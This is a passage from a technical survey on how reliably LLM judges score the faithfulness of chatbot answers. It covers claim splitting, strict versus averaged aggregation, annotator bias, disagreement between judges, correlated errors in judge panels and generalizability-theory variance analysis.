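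Comparing the verdicts may be more useful than averaging them. A team could run the judge several times each on the original wording and on paraphrases that someone has checked. If the verdicts vary as much on the original as on the paraphrases, rewording isn't the main problem. If they are consistent on the original but differ between paraphrases, a person should read the claim, because either the judge is reacting to style or the paraphrases have exposed an ambiguity in the original.

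## Does it matter whether a claim, a sentence or a whole answer is judged?

Some evaluators compare the whole answer with the source and give one verdict. Others split the answer into claims, judge each claim and combine the verdicts. Splitting adds a source of variation, because a person or program can divide the same text into claims in different ways.

The best-known splitting method is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check biographies written by language models. One model breaks a biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain a single piece of information, and another checks each statement against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally,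 and pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. The first assumption fails in borderline cases, and under the second, a wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name.

### Two ways to combine the verdicts

Let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge decides that the source supports claim $i$, and 0 if not. For an answer with $n$ claims, the share rule takes the mean of the verdicts and the strict rule takes the minimum:

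$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \qquad\qquad \text{strict} = \min_i v_i$$

*EvoTrustRAG* (2026), which evaluates answers based on retrieved documents, counts an answer as a failure if the documents contradict or don't support even one claim. In one of its tests, *CREDENCE* (2026) instead uses the majority verdict on a statement's parts, so a statement with two supported parts and one false part passes.

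Suppose chatbots A and B each answer a question about the Eiffel Tower with ten claims, and the source supports nine of A's and five of B's. The share rule gives A 90% and B 50%, while the strict rule fails both. On a second question, the source supports nine of A's ten claims and all ten of B's. Over the two questions, A leads by an average of 90% to 75% under the share rule, but B leads by one pass to none under the strict rule. Someone looking for background reading might prefer A, but a firm that sends out answers without checking them would have reason to prefer B.

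### How small errors add up

If a judge wrongly flags a share $e$ of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, the strict rule fails a fully supported answer with probability

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one claim in an answer with 20 supported claims is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one supported claim in 390.

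False alarms also make good and bad answers harder to tell apart. Suppose one of the 20 claims is unsupported and the judge catches such claims 80% of the time. The answer then fails about 92% of the time, often because of a false alarm about another claim. A fully supported answer fails 64% of the time, so a failure is only weak evidence that an answer contains an unsupported claim.

The calculation changes if the judge's mistakes are related. If the judge rejected every claim in 5% of the supported answers and none in the rest, only 5% of the answers would fail. If it made exactly one mistake in each answer, all of them would fail. Real judges probably fall between these extremes. For example, a quarter of the sources might be confusing, and the judge might wrongly flag 20% of the claims based on them but make no mistakes on the others. Its overall error rate would still be 5%, and about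 25% of supported answers would fail. The average score under the share rule is 95% in all these cases.

Splitting a sentence into claims can make a judge's mistakes related. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give the example of a sentence about two trophies that Ronaldo won at the football club Corinthians. Their software may attach the club to both trophies, so a judge that is wrong about the club can reject both claims. A team that uses the strict rule should therefore test its judge on whole answers that it knows to be supported, because the error rate per claim isn't enough to predict how many answers will fail.

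### Different splits, different scores

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much FActScore depends on how a text is split into claims. They took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models and split them in seven ways, without changing the text or the model that checked the claims. The table shows four of the methods.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Average FActScore | FActScore of GPT-4 |
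|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% |
| Prompt from FActScore | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% |
| Prompt with examples split as finely as possible | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% |
| Grammar-based parser | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% |

GPT-4 ranked first under every method except the parser, where it ranked third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. Most of the spread in average scores came from the parser, and without it they ranged only from 33.0% to 35.3%. The parser produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and about 14% of its claims did not follow from the sentence it had split, compared with 2 to 6% for the other methods.

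The number of claims would matter far more under the strict rule. GPT-4's biographies averaged 36 claims with the WiCE prompt and 78 with the finest split. If a judge independently flagged 5% of supported claims, a fully supported biography would fail 84% of the time with 36 claims and 98% of the time with 78.

These models are now old, but newer ones still split text very differently depending on the method. Liu and colleagues used a large open model from 2026 to apply three methods to the same 200 long answers, and obtained 5,198, 10,032 and 10,686 claims. On a set of 157 biographies, scores from all three methods correlated well with human scores (0.86 to 0.91, depending on the method and model). But the methods found similar numbers of claims in the biographies (3,253 to 3,567), so these correlations don't show that the scores would still agree when one method finds twice as many claims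 as another.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a two-sentence text. The first sentence says that France is in Europe, and the second says that its population in 2026 is 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. One method treats each sentence as a claim. Another splits the second sentence into three claims, about the number, the year and the excluded departments. If only the year were wrong, the share of correct claims would be 50% under the first method and 75% under the second.

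A splitter can also change what the text says. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, warns that it may correct a false date of birth, so that the judge approves a claim the chatbot never made. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. This would remove the corrected date, but the false one would still be missing from the list, so the chatbot wouldn't be penalised for it.

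### Does splitting make verdicts more accurate?

Splitting shows where an answer goes wrong, but it doesn't always improve the verdict on the whole answer. Liu and colleagues tested it on ClearFacts, the corrected dataset of short statements with their evidence. The larger of two judges had an F1 score of 86.2 without splitting and 81.1 to 85.9 with the three splitting methods. The smaller judge scored 87.6 without splitting and 81.5 to 83.5 with it. Liu and colleagues found that their own method did worse mainly because it rejected supported statements, since a whole statement failed if any part was rejected. However, short statements leave little to gain from splitting, and the judges were given the evidence, so the test couldn't show whether smaller claims make evidence easier to find.

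Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, judge answers against reference answers. When the bad answers were common misconceptions, listing and checking each claim was 0.5 to 3.25 percentage points more accurate than judging the whole answer. When the bad answers were merely incomplete, judging the whole answer was 1.75 to 15.5 points more accurate, because checking the claims in an answer doesn't show what it leaves out. An omission doesn't make an answer unfaithful, so the results for misconceptions are more relevant to faithfulness. Those results suggest that checking claims separately helps a little, although the good answers in this test were exact copies of the reference and therefore easy to accept.

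How the verdicts were combined may explain why the two studies disagree. Zhang's judges listed the claims and gave an overall verdict in a single reply, so they could take the whole answer into account. In the other study, the judge checked each part separately, and under the strict rule any false alarm decided the overall verdict. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries a compromise in which the judge rechecks each fact with the full statement in view before applying the strict rule.

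### True claims that mislead together

Some errors appear only when claims are read together. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else on Wikipedia. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of another man, known for American football. Each claim is true of one of them, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%, but it describes a person who never existed. A claim-by-claim check of faithfulness would also miss the error if the source covered both men.

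Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks the group against that page alone. Human annotators used both methods to score 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
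| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied more from the passages supplied, but lower on D-FActScore because it was worse at distinguishing people with the same name. Chiang and Lee chose names that several people share, so the two metrics would differ less for most biographies.

Checking each claim separately doesn't catch false connections between true claims. For example, the sentence "Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan" is false, although both claims in it are true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents a benchmark of texts, made from summaries of books and television episodes, in which the individual claims are correct but the overall story is false. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature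 that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split.

### Do people apply the strict rule?

An evaluator who reads the whole answer can notice a false connection but may overlook a small error in one sentence. Most summarization benchmarks define faithfulness strictly, but many have only one human label per summary. *Averaging Bias* tests whether annotators follow the strict definition or accept a summary when most of it is faithful.

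Five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged every sentence separately. For each summary, the researchers calculated the minimum and the mean of the sentence verdicts, then checked which correlated better with the human labels. If the annotators were strict and the judge perfect, the minimum would match the labels exactly and have a correlation of 1. The mean would also do well. If a summary has $M$ sentences and each is independently faithful with probability $p$, the squared correlation between the mean and the labels is

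$$\frac{M\,p^{M-1}}{1+p+\dots+p^{M-1}}$$

Suppose a strict annotator calls a summary faithful only if every sentence is. If a summary has three sentences, each independently faithful with probability $p = 0.9$, the annotator's label has a correlation of 0.95 with the mean of the sentence scores and 1 with the minimum, provided the judge makes no mistakes. The gap is so small that a judge's mistakes could reverse it, because wrongly flagging one sentence of a faithful summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.67. The researchers therefore calculated, for each benchmark, the error rate per sentence below which strict annotators' labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean. If the judge's error rate is below that threshold and the mean still does at least as well, the annotators weren't applying the strict rule.

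| Benchmark | Error threshold | Judges' estimated error rates | Judges for which the mean did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 17.5% | 12–16% | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other (mostly answers to questions) | 32.2% | 14–29% | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm (mostly summaries of long documents) | None below 50% | 13–28% | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval (news summaries) | None below 50% | 10–24% | 5 of 5 |

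The researchers conclude that the labels contain a measurable averaging bias, but the two benchmarks with unanimous results are weak evidence for it. HaluEval's creators assumed that the original summaries were faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful ones, so its labels don't come from annotators. On AggreFact-Other, even a rule that accepts a text if *any* sentence is faithful matched the labels better than the strict rule did, for all five judges. Annotators are unlikely to have been that lenient, so the judges probably flagged too many sentences.

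The error rates are also uncertain, because they come from only 25 summaries per benchmark. On AggreFact-CNN, the 95% interval for every judge extends above the threshold. Many of that benchmark's labels were calculated from individual errors that annotators marked, so they don't reflect anyone's overall impression.

Even a clear result wouldn't prove that people average. Suppose an annotator tries to be strict but overlooks 40% of faulty sentences. A summary with one faulty sentence would pass 40% of the time, and a summary with three would pass 6% of the time. The labels would depend on the number of errors, much as they would if the annotator were averaging.

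There is better evidence that the labels miss real errors. The researchers looked for summaries labelled "faithful" that contained a sentence all five judges had flagged. Leaving out HaluEval, they reviewed 51 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 37 were unfaithful. One was a leftover website link to news about Manchester United.

The same thing happens within sentences. The researchers took about 10,000 sentences from *TofuEval* and another dataset, each labelled by people, and split them into roughly five claims each. They then reviewed 20 sentences that people had passed but in which all five judges had rejected a claim, and found errors in nine. One sentence gave the wrong number for a council resolution, and another said that a vote was unanimous when the source reported only that it had passed. The review didn't confirm the judges' objection in the other 11 cases, so splitting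 sentences into claims can produce many false alarms even when five judges agree.

### Judges trained or scored on these labels

Labels favour lenient judges whether annotators average over errors or overlook them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 summaries, and eight of those labelled "faithful" contain a small error. A judge that applies the strict rule perfectly will agree with 92% of the labels, while a judge that ignores exactly those eight errors will agree with all of them. Researchers who choose a judge by its agreement with the labels would pick the worse one.

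A judge trained on such labels may learn the same tolerance, and so may any chatbot trained to score well with that judge. *Averaging Bias* raises this possibility but doesn't train a model to test it.

Benchmark designers can avoid averaging by asking annotators for a verdict on each sentence or claim and having a program apply the strict rule. Bao and colleagues similarly took the worst label that each annotator gave to any part of a summary. Annotators can still miss errors, and a single false alarm from an annotator fails the whole answer, just as one from a judge does. An annotator who wrongly rejects 1% of faithful sentences would fail about 14% of faithful 15-sentence summaries, so a second person should check the rejected sentences before the program applies the rule.

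## Do different automated judges agree, and does a panel help?

Published comparisons mostly rank automated judges by accuracy. But two judges with similar scores often aren't interchangeable, because they can make different mistakes.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Godbole and Jia tested the largest MiniCheck classifier and GPT-4 Turbo on 14 datasets. The two judges had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims), about 77%. Of the claims that at least one judge flagged as unsupported, both flagged less than 50% on five of the datasets and less than 65% on nine.

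Two judges can share two thirds of their flags and still have an overlap of only 50%. If each judge flags 90 claims and 60 of those are the same, they flag 120 different claims between them, and the 60 they share are half of that total. Still, a team that reads one judge's flags to learn what its chatbot gets wrong would get a partly different list from the other judge.

The judges' flags overlapped less on datasets where unsupported claims were rare. This is probably because a larger share of the flags on those datasets were false alarms, and two judges are less likely to flag the same claim when it is a false alarm than when the claim really is unsupported.

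Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many of a judge's mistakes are missed errors and how many are false alarms. A judge that flags claims more readily catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones, so the average of its accuracy on the two groups can stay the same. On the ExpertQA dataset, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. The MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but with the two percentages nearly swapped.

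This matters as soon as someone uses the judge to estimate an error rate. Let $\pi$ be the true share of unsupported claims, $s$ the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and $u$ the share of unsupported claims that it catches. The judge will report an error rate of

$$E = \pi u + (1-\pi)(1-s)$$

If 20% of a chatbot's claims are unsupported, GPT-4 Turbo would report an error rate of 36%, based on its figures on ExpertQA. A judge with those figures reversed would report 51%.

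Comparing two chatbots ought to be safer, because part of the judge's error cancels out. If $s$ and $u$ are the same for both chatbots, the reported difference is

$$E_1 - E_2 = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(s + u - 1)$$

Since $s + u$ is twice the balanced accuracy, judges with equal balanced accuracy shrink the gap by the same factor. At a balanced accuracy of 77%, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 5.4 points. But $s$ and $u$ can differ between chatbots. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models but by only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so it would have exaggerated the small models' disadvantage.

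A judge also doesn't always err in the same direction. On the interview summaries in *TofuEval*, all five judges that Godbole and Jia tested had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated every system's error rate, while two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it. On another dataset, RAGTruth, the judges consistently overestimated error rates.

Godbole and Jia also report that, on average, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of system pairs and the largest MiniCheck model misjudged 20%. A pair counts as misjudged if the judge finds a statistically significant difference where the human labels show none, or the reverse. No judge put a system significantly ahead when the human labels put it significantly behind. In most pairs, the human labels showed no significant difference between the two systems, so a judge that never reported a difference would also have been right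 about most pairs.

### What happens when someone replaces the judge

Godbole and Jia's judges are now old, but newer ones disagree too. *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, compared the judgements of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 on the same 200 answers for each measure. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.51 for faithfulness. For factual correctness it was 0.68 on answers to questions and 0.55 on summaries, which are longer and leave the judge more to interpret.

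Random variation explains little of the disagreement between judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the faithfulness score of one answer had a standard deviation of 0.043 when GPT-4o mini judged it ten times, and 0.100 across the three judges. If the other two judges are about as noisy as GPT-4o mini, noise accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance between judges. Across all the benchmark's measures, the spread between judges was two to four times the spread when one judge repeated its scoring.

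Some of the disagreement arose because some judges were stricter than others. Mistral's average faithfulness score was 0.898 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.823. The developers examined answers on which the scores diverged and found that GPT-4o mini called an answer unfaithful unless the context stated a causal link outright, even if the answer matched the reference exactly, whereas Llama accepted reasonable inferences. Strictness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because judges that differed only in strictness would have ranked the answers in much the same order, and the average rank correlation between them was only 0.55.

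Stronger models don't necessarily agree more with each other. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 score the faithfulness of 220 answers using the same instructions, and kappa was 0.35. In a separate check, replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the faithfulness scores of four retrieval systems but not their ranking. Levy and colleagues therefore rely on rankings and treat the scores as approximate.

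Rankings are less dependable when the systems are close. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only some of the parts. A model handled a part correctly if it answered from the material alone, or made no claim when the material did not cover the part. With Haiku as the judge, Haiku's own answers scored 54% and Llama's scored 44% (95% interval for the difference, 1 to 19 points). With Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same answers, Haiku scored 30% and Llama 32% (95% interval, −11 to 8 points).

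Sonnet flagged answers that went slightly beyond the material more often than Haiku did. For example, an answer might state that "the score needed is 6.5" in an English test when the material says only that most programmes require it. Sonnet found unsupported additions in 56% of Haiku's answers to the covered parts, compared with 25% when Haiku judged itself. For Llama's answers, the figures were 41% with Sonnet as judge and 26% with Haiku. Haiku may have judged its own answers more leniently, but Mohammadi can't separate that from general leniency.

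The pilot has only 30 cases, and the first interval barely excludes zero. Mohammadi also gives no interval for the change between judges, so some of the contrast could be due to chance. It is also unclear which judge is more accurate. On 30 parts from a different set of answers, Mohammadi's own labels matched Haiku's verdicts 20 times and Sonnet's 22 times.

The largest test of swapping judges concerns preferences, where there is no source to check. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses on which users had already voted, then ranked nine chatbots by each model's verdicts. Of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots, the rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put two in a different order from the users' ranking, while the ranking from GPT-6 Luna differed on 15. Luna's disagreement with users about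 which responses are better may have little to do with its ability to check a claim.

Agreement can be much higher when judges mark checklist items or make right-or-wrong decisions, which leave less room for each judge to apply its own standard. *ARE-bench* (2026), which evaluates AI research agents, had two judges mark the same 9,874 checklist items. They agreed on 93%, with a kappa of 0.72, and the rank correlation between their orderings of the agents was 0.96. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), three judges from different companies were unanimous on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings of answers, although wrong answers were rare, which makes high raw agreement easier to reach.

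Judges can still disagree when the items are specific. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models judged the same set of assertions. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of them, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%. The choice of judge therefore changed the pass rate by as much as 22 percentage points.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

The usual remedy is a panel, in which several judges vote and the majority decides. This works very well if the judges make their mistakes independently, because the others usually outvote a judge that is wrong, but the extra votes add little if the judges tend to be wrong about the same claims.

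Statisticians have a formula for the loss. Let each judge's error on an item be 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that every judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The average error of $n$ judges then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

With $m$ independent judges the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of votes:

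$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0, every vote counts in full. If $r$ is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured $r$ for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was natural language inference, here with three possible labels: one text implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so

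$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

Adding more judges to the panel would hardly help. A tenth judge with the same correlation would raise the figure to 2.21, and no number of such judges could raise it above $1/r$, which is about 2.6.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. Kohli calculates that if their errors were independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. The judges were therefore unanimous on 319 items, and about 9% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong.

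Some of these shared errors may be reasonable alternatives to the majority label, since people also disagreed on many of the items. But that can't be the main explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people had chosen the same label.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report a higher figure of 3.51 effective votes from ten judges. The judges were five small open models with two prompts each, and they chose the better of two responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. Nine judges with that correlation would still be worth 3.40 votes, so the extra judge doesn't explain the difference.

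A panel with more effective votes isn't necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 of the comparisons. These three judges had an error correlation of 0.56 and amounted to 1.41 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. On the same comparisons, the ten small judges amounted to 3.75 effective votes, and their majority was right 60.3% of the time, counting ties as wrong. The formula measures only how much the votes duplicate one another, so a panel of inaccurate judges can still have a high effective vote count.

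Ten judges who each assess 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but treating these as 1,000 separate observations can make differences look statistically significant when they are not. When Hossain and colleagues analysed votes this way, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared once they counted each item only once.

### Can a panel beat its best member?

Besides correlated errors, unequal accuracy can make a panel less reliable than its best judge. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the best one. A panel also gains little if its members differ mainly in strictness. If Claude in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* had passed everything that GPT-5.4 passed, and GPT-5.4 had passed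 everything that Gemini passed, the majority verdict would always have matched GPT-5.4's.

But a panel can also do better than any of its members, even when their errors are strongly correlated. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models, each run with three prompts, checked whether a product description supported a stated attribute, such as the colour silver. They could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown", so the task is close to a faithfulness check. The table compares this panel with Kohli's, which judged three sets of inference items and one set of paired responses.

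| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI (inference) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, SNLI (inference) | 9 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI (likelier explanation) | 9 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench (better response) | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues (product attributes) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |

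The two studies found similar correlations but opposite results, so a team can't predict from the correlation alone whether a panel will beat its best judge.

The labels in the product study are biased towards the panel, however. Scarinci and colleagues generated each description with an intended label, and accepted that label without review whenever the panel agreed with it, which happened for 89% of the products. An expert audit of 400 such cases implies that about 2.1% of all the final labels are wrong, and that the panel's mistakes on those products were counted as correct. Its true accuracy is therefore about 93%. The best single judge's accuracy could be from 90% to 94%, depending on how often it was marked wrong for contradicting an incorrect label. The panel may still be more accurate, but a three-point lead overstates its advantage.

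A team also needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best before using it alone. Without them, it is fairer to compare the panel with a typical judge. Single judges in the product study averaged 88.0% accuracy, well below the panel. Kohli likewise notes that earlier research favouring panels had compared them with their average member. A panel therefore gives reasonable protection against picking a bad judge, even where it can't improve on a good one.

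In Han and Kim's study of preferences, requiring two judges to agree either caught no mistakes or left most pairings undecided. Users had clearly preferred one chatbot in 23 pairings. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the users' favourite in 22 of them and were wrong about the same one, so requiring them to agree did not catch the mistake. Luna reached a clear conclusion in only 14 pairings and was right in seven. Accepting Luna's conclusions only when Haiku shared them left eight, seven of them right, but 15 pairings were then undecided. Without the users' votes, nobody could have known whether a second judge was filtering out mistakes or repeating them.

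More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes have not solved the problem. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if its judges erred independently. Hossain and colleagues tested, on eight sets of human-labelled claims, two rules that give less weight to judges that err together. Neither rule identified correct verdicts more precisely than a simple majority vote.

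### Another vote, another model or a person?

Adding a different model usually improves a panel's accuracy more than giving the same model another prompt. In the product study, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between different prompts for the same model, compared with 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts, which takes the same number of requests.

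Judges from different companies do not necessarily make independent errors. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different ones, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was just 0.07.

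That makes a small model look like an attractive addition to a panel. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because ties counted as errors and only the six-judge panel could tie. On the first dataset, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each did better alone. A team with about a hundred trusted labels can test whether a candidate is worth adding by checking how often it is right and whether it is right when the others are wrong.

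When the judges are split, a human reviewer is more useful than another model. In the product study, the panel was right 98.8% of the time when more than 85% of the judges agreed, but 79.5% when 50 to 70% agreed and 65.1% when fewer than half did. If a person reviewed every product on which 70% or fewer of the judges agreed, they would check 11% of the products and catch about half of the panel's measured errors.

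People are also less likely to share the models' blind spots. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the inference items are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. The "correct" labels came from the same pool of people, which probably raises the human figure. Where an outside record exists, it can be better than either people or models. In *HALLMARK*, a database did better on the real papers that most models had called invented.

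Reviewing only the split votes would miss the errors that the judges share. In the product study this might not matter much, since the auditor found no mistakes in 100 unanimous verdicts. But in Kohli's study, a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have missed the 29 items on which nine models chose the same wrong label. Reviewers should therefore also do a blind check of a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

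## How much variation comes from each source, and what reduces it?

A team that can collect a few thousand more verdicts could use them to cover more questions, judges, wordings of the instructions or runs. The best choice depends on which of these causes the most variation in the scores. Education researchers developed generalizability theory to answer this question for exams. The theory divides measurement error by source, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, whereas the older classical test theory puts all the error into a single term.

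Suppose several judges score several chatbots' answers to the same questions, and each judge scores every answer more than once. Call each question, with its source, an item. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, writes the score that judge $j$ gives system $s$ on item $i$ in run $r$ as a sum:

$$X_{sijr} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_j + \nu_{ij} + \nu_s + \nu_{sj} + \nu_{si} + \nu_{sij} + \varepsilon_{sijr}$$

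Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and the team wants to know $\nu_s$, which is how far a system lies above or below that average. Some items are hard for every system ($\nu_i$), and some judges are strict with every system ($\nu_j$). The terms with several subscripts are interactions. A system may do unusually well on one item ($\nu_{si}$), and a judge may favour one system ($\nu_{sj}$) or be strict on one item ($\nu_{ij}$). A judge's reaction to one particular answer is $\nu_{sij}$. The last term is the variation between runs. The wording of the instructions adds a term $\nu_w$ and further interactions, such as $\nu_{sw}$ for a wording that favours one system.

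If two systems answer the same items and the same judges score both, $\nu_i$, $\nu_j$ and $\nu_{ij}$ cancel when the team subtracts one average from the other. With $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs, the error variance of each system's average is then

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_j n_r} + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{n_i n_j}$$

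The difference between the two averages has variance $2\sigma_\delta^2$. Anand defines the minimum detectable difference as

$$\text{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$$

A measured difference smaller than this is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But a true difference of exactly this size would give a significant result only about half the time. A true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large to be detected in four comparisons out of five.

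### Ten times as many items

As an invented example, suppose faithfulness scores run from 0 to 100, with $\sigma_{si}^2 = 400$, $\sigma_{sj}^2 = 16$, $\sigma_{sij}^2 = 200$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 100$. Since $\sigma_{sj} = 4$, a judge typically favours or penalises a given system by about 4 points.

| Items | Judges | Runs | Item term | Judge term | Other terms | MDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 1.5 | 12.2 points |
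| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 0.15 | 11.2 points |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 1.2 | 12.1 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 7.8 points |

Using ten times as many items barely reduces the MDD, because the judge term doesn't contain $n_i$. A judge that likes one chatbot's style will like it just as much over 2,000 answers as over 200, so the extra items only measure that judge's preference more precisely. Even with unlimited items, the MDD would be 11.1 points. Adding two judges instead reduces it far more and takes less than a third as many verdicts as using ten times the items.

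Adding judges helps only if their preferences differ. In the model, a preference that all judges share becomes part of the system's estimated quality, and judges with correlated errors amount to fewer independent votes than there are judges.

### What researchers have measured

Three studies from 2026 estimate these variances, but none was designed to measure faithfulness. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used judgements of whether chatbots' responses were safe and, separately, multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. Anand had nine judges rate the general quality of answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a scale from 0 to 5. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models rate transcripts of 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as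 sentiment and the clarity of management's answers.

| Study | Task | Faithfulness? | Shares of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | Safety of responses | No | Judges 43.8%, items 20.8%, item–judge 16.7%, wording–judge 12.4% |
| Messing | Multiple-choice questions | No | Items 80%, item–system 10.5%, all wording terms 2.7% |
| Anand | General quality, on MT-Bench | No | Systems 4.5% |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri | Earnings calls | No | Texts 34.4%, models 33.4%, remainder 32.2% |

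These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Messing's are shares of the uncertainty in an average score, while the others are shares of the variance in individual scores. In Messing's case, averaging has already shrunk the contribution of some sources.

Messing's 43.8% also comes from differences in how strict the judges are overall. These differences affect a claim such as "94% of the responses are safe", but they cancel out when the same judges compare two systems. Messing's model leaves out $\nu_{sj}$, the term that limits such a comparison.

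Boustanifar and Mansouri found the same contrast between levels and rankings. Only 34.4% of the variance came from differences between texts that the models agreed on. Averaging the scores from all seven models gave reliable rankings of the calls (a coefficient of at least 0.80) for ten of the 13 measures, but reliable score levels for only five.

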